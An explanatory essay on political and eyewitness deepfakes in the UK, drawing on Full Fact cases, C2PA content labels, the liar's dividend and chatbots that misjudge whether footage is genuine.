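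How easily people can check a fake depends on what it alleges, and one British case was relatively easy to check. According to The Observer's *Deepfakes are undermining faith in politics* (2026), friends and colleagues of the Conservative MP George Freeman bombarded him with messages accusing him of betrayal after a deepfake seemed to show him leaving the party for Reform UK. The deepfake fooled even people who knew him. But an MP who had really changed parties would have said so openly, so anyone who asked him first would have had a reliable answer.

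**Invented eyewitness footage.** A video of an event seems to let viewers see for themselves, so they may hardly ask who posted it. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) covers a clip in which a woman argues that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because they disturb Muslims. The woman doesn't represent anybody. Full Fact's *Video compilation of police tackling ‘scooter thieves’ is fake* (2026) covers a clip that seemed to show police officers catching criminals. Of nine AI fact checks that Full Fact listed in autumn 2026, at least five concerned invented scenes like these, such as a march, an army convoy and a police officer confronting protesters who were filming coaches of migrants, while only three concerned words falsely attributed to a famous person.

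One such clip may do very little, but many together may give people a false picture of how common something is. A viewer who learns that one clip was fake may still think that such things happen. Full Fact and the University of Westminster accounted for this sort of harm by including the cumulative effect of repeated exposure in their assessment.

C2PA labels have their best chance against invented scenes, because there is no real event to caption and AI is the obvious way to make the footage. But they work only if the forger uses a generator that marks its output, and older clips stay in circulation. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) found that the clip, now linked to supposed Ukrainian military losses, had been circulating since 2025, before the EU's marking rules applied.

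It is also easy to overstate how much AI adds. In another of Full Fact's cases, people shared two videos as evidence of attacks on Riyadh's airport, one AI-generated and the other old footage of Dubai's airport. The false claim could be made without AI, and a label on the AI clip might have made the Dubai footage more believable. AI adds more in the church-bells argument, because real footage of a stranger saying exactly the right inflammatory thing is much harder to find than footage of an old explosion.

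Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on tape can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Marchal and colleagues cite an Indian politician who said that scandalous audio clips of him were deepfakes. A speaker can use this excuse even if nobody has made a fake, and it becomes more plausible as generators improve. Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) reports a March 2026 YouGov poll in which only 3% of UK adults found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated.

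Chatbots can add to the confusion by misjudging whether images and videos are real. Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* reports that Grok, X's chatbot, labelled a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake, in a case that drew two million views. Grok also accepted a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting as real. In a trial of several chatbots, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models it asked identified an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real.

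Someone who relies on a chatbot can therefore either believe a false claim or reject an accurate one. Cunliffe-Jones counts both errors as harmful, since wrongly calling an accurate claim false adds to people's undue distrust of information about as much as a substantively false claim adds to their reasons for distrust. Each addition is tiny, and the total seems hard to measure.

A signed record is more useful against this harm than against any of the nine incidents, because an honest person who wants to prove that a recording is real has reason to keep the record intact. If a journalist's camera signed the footage when it was shot, and very few forgers can obtain such a signature, the politician will find it hard to keep claiming the footage is fake, even if most genuine footage remains unsigned. But a passer-by or a frightened employee with an old phone would have no such proof, and the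 politician could cite the missing record as a further reason to doubt the recording.
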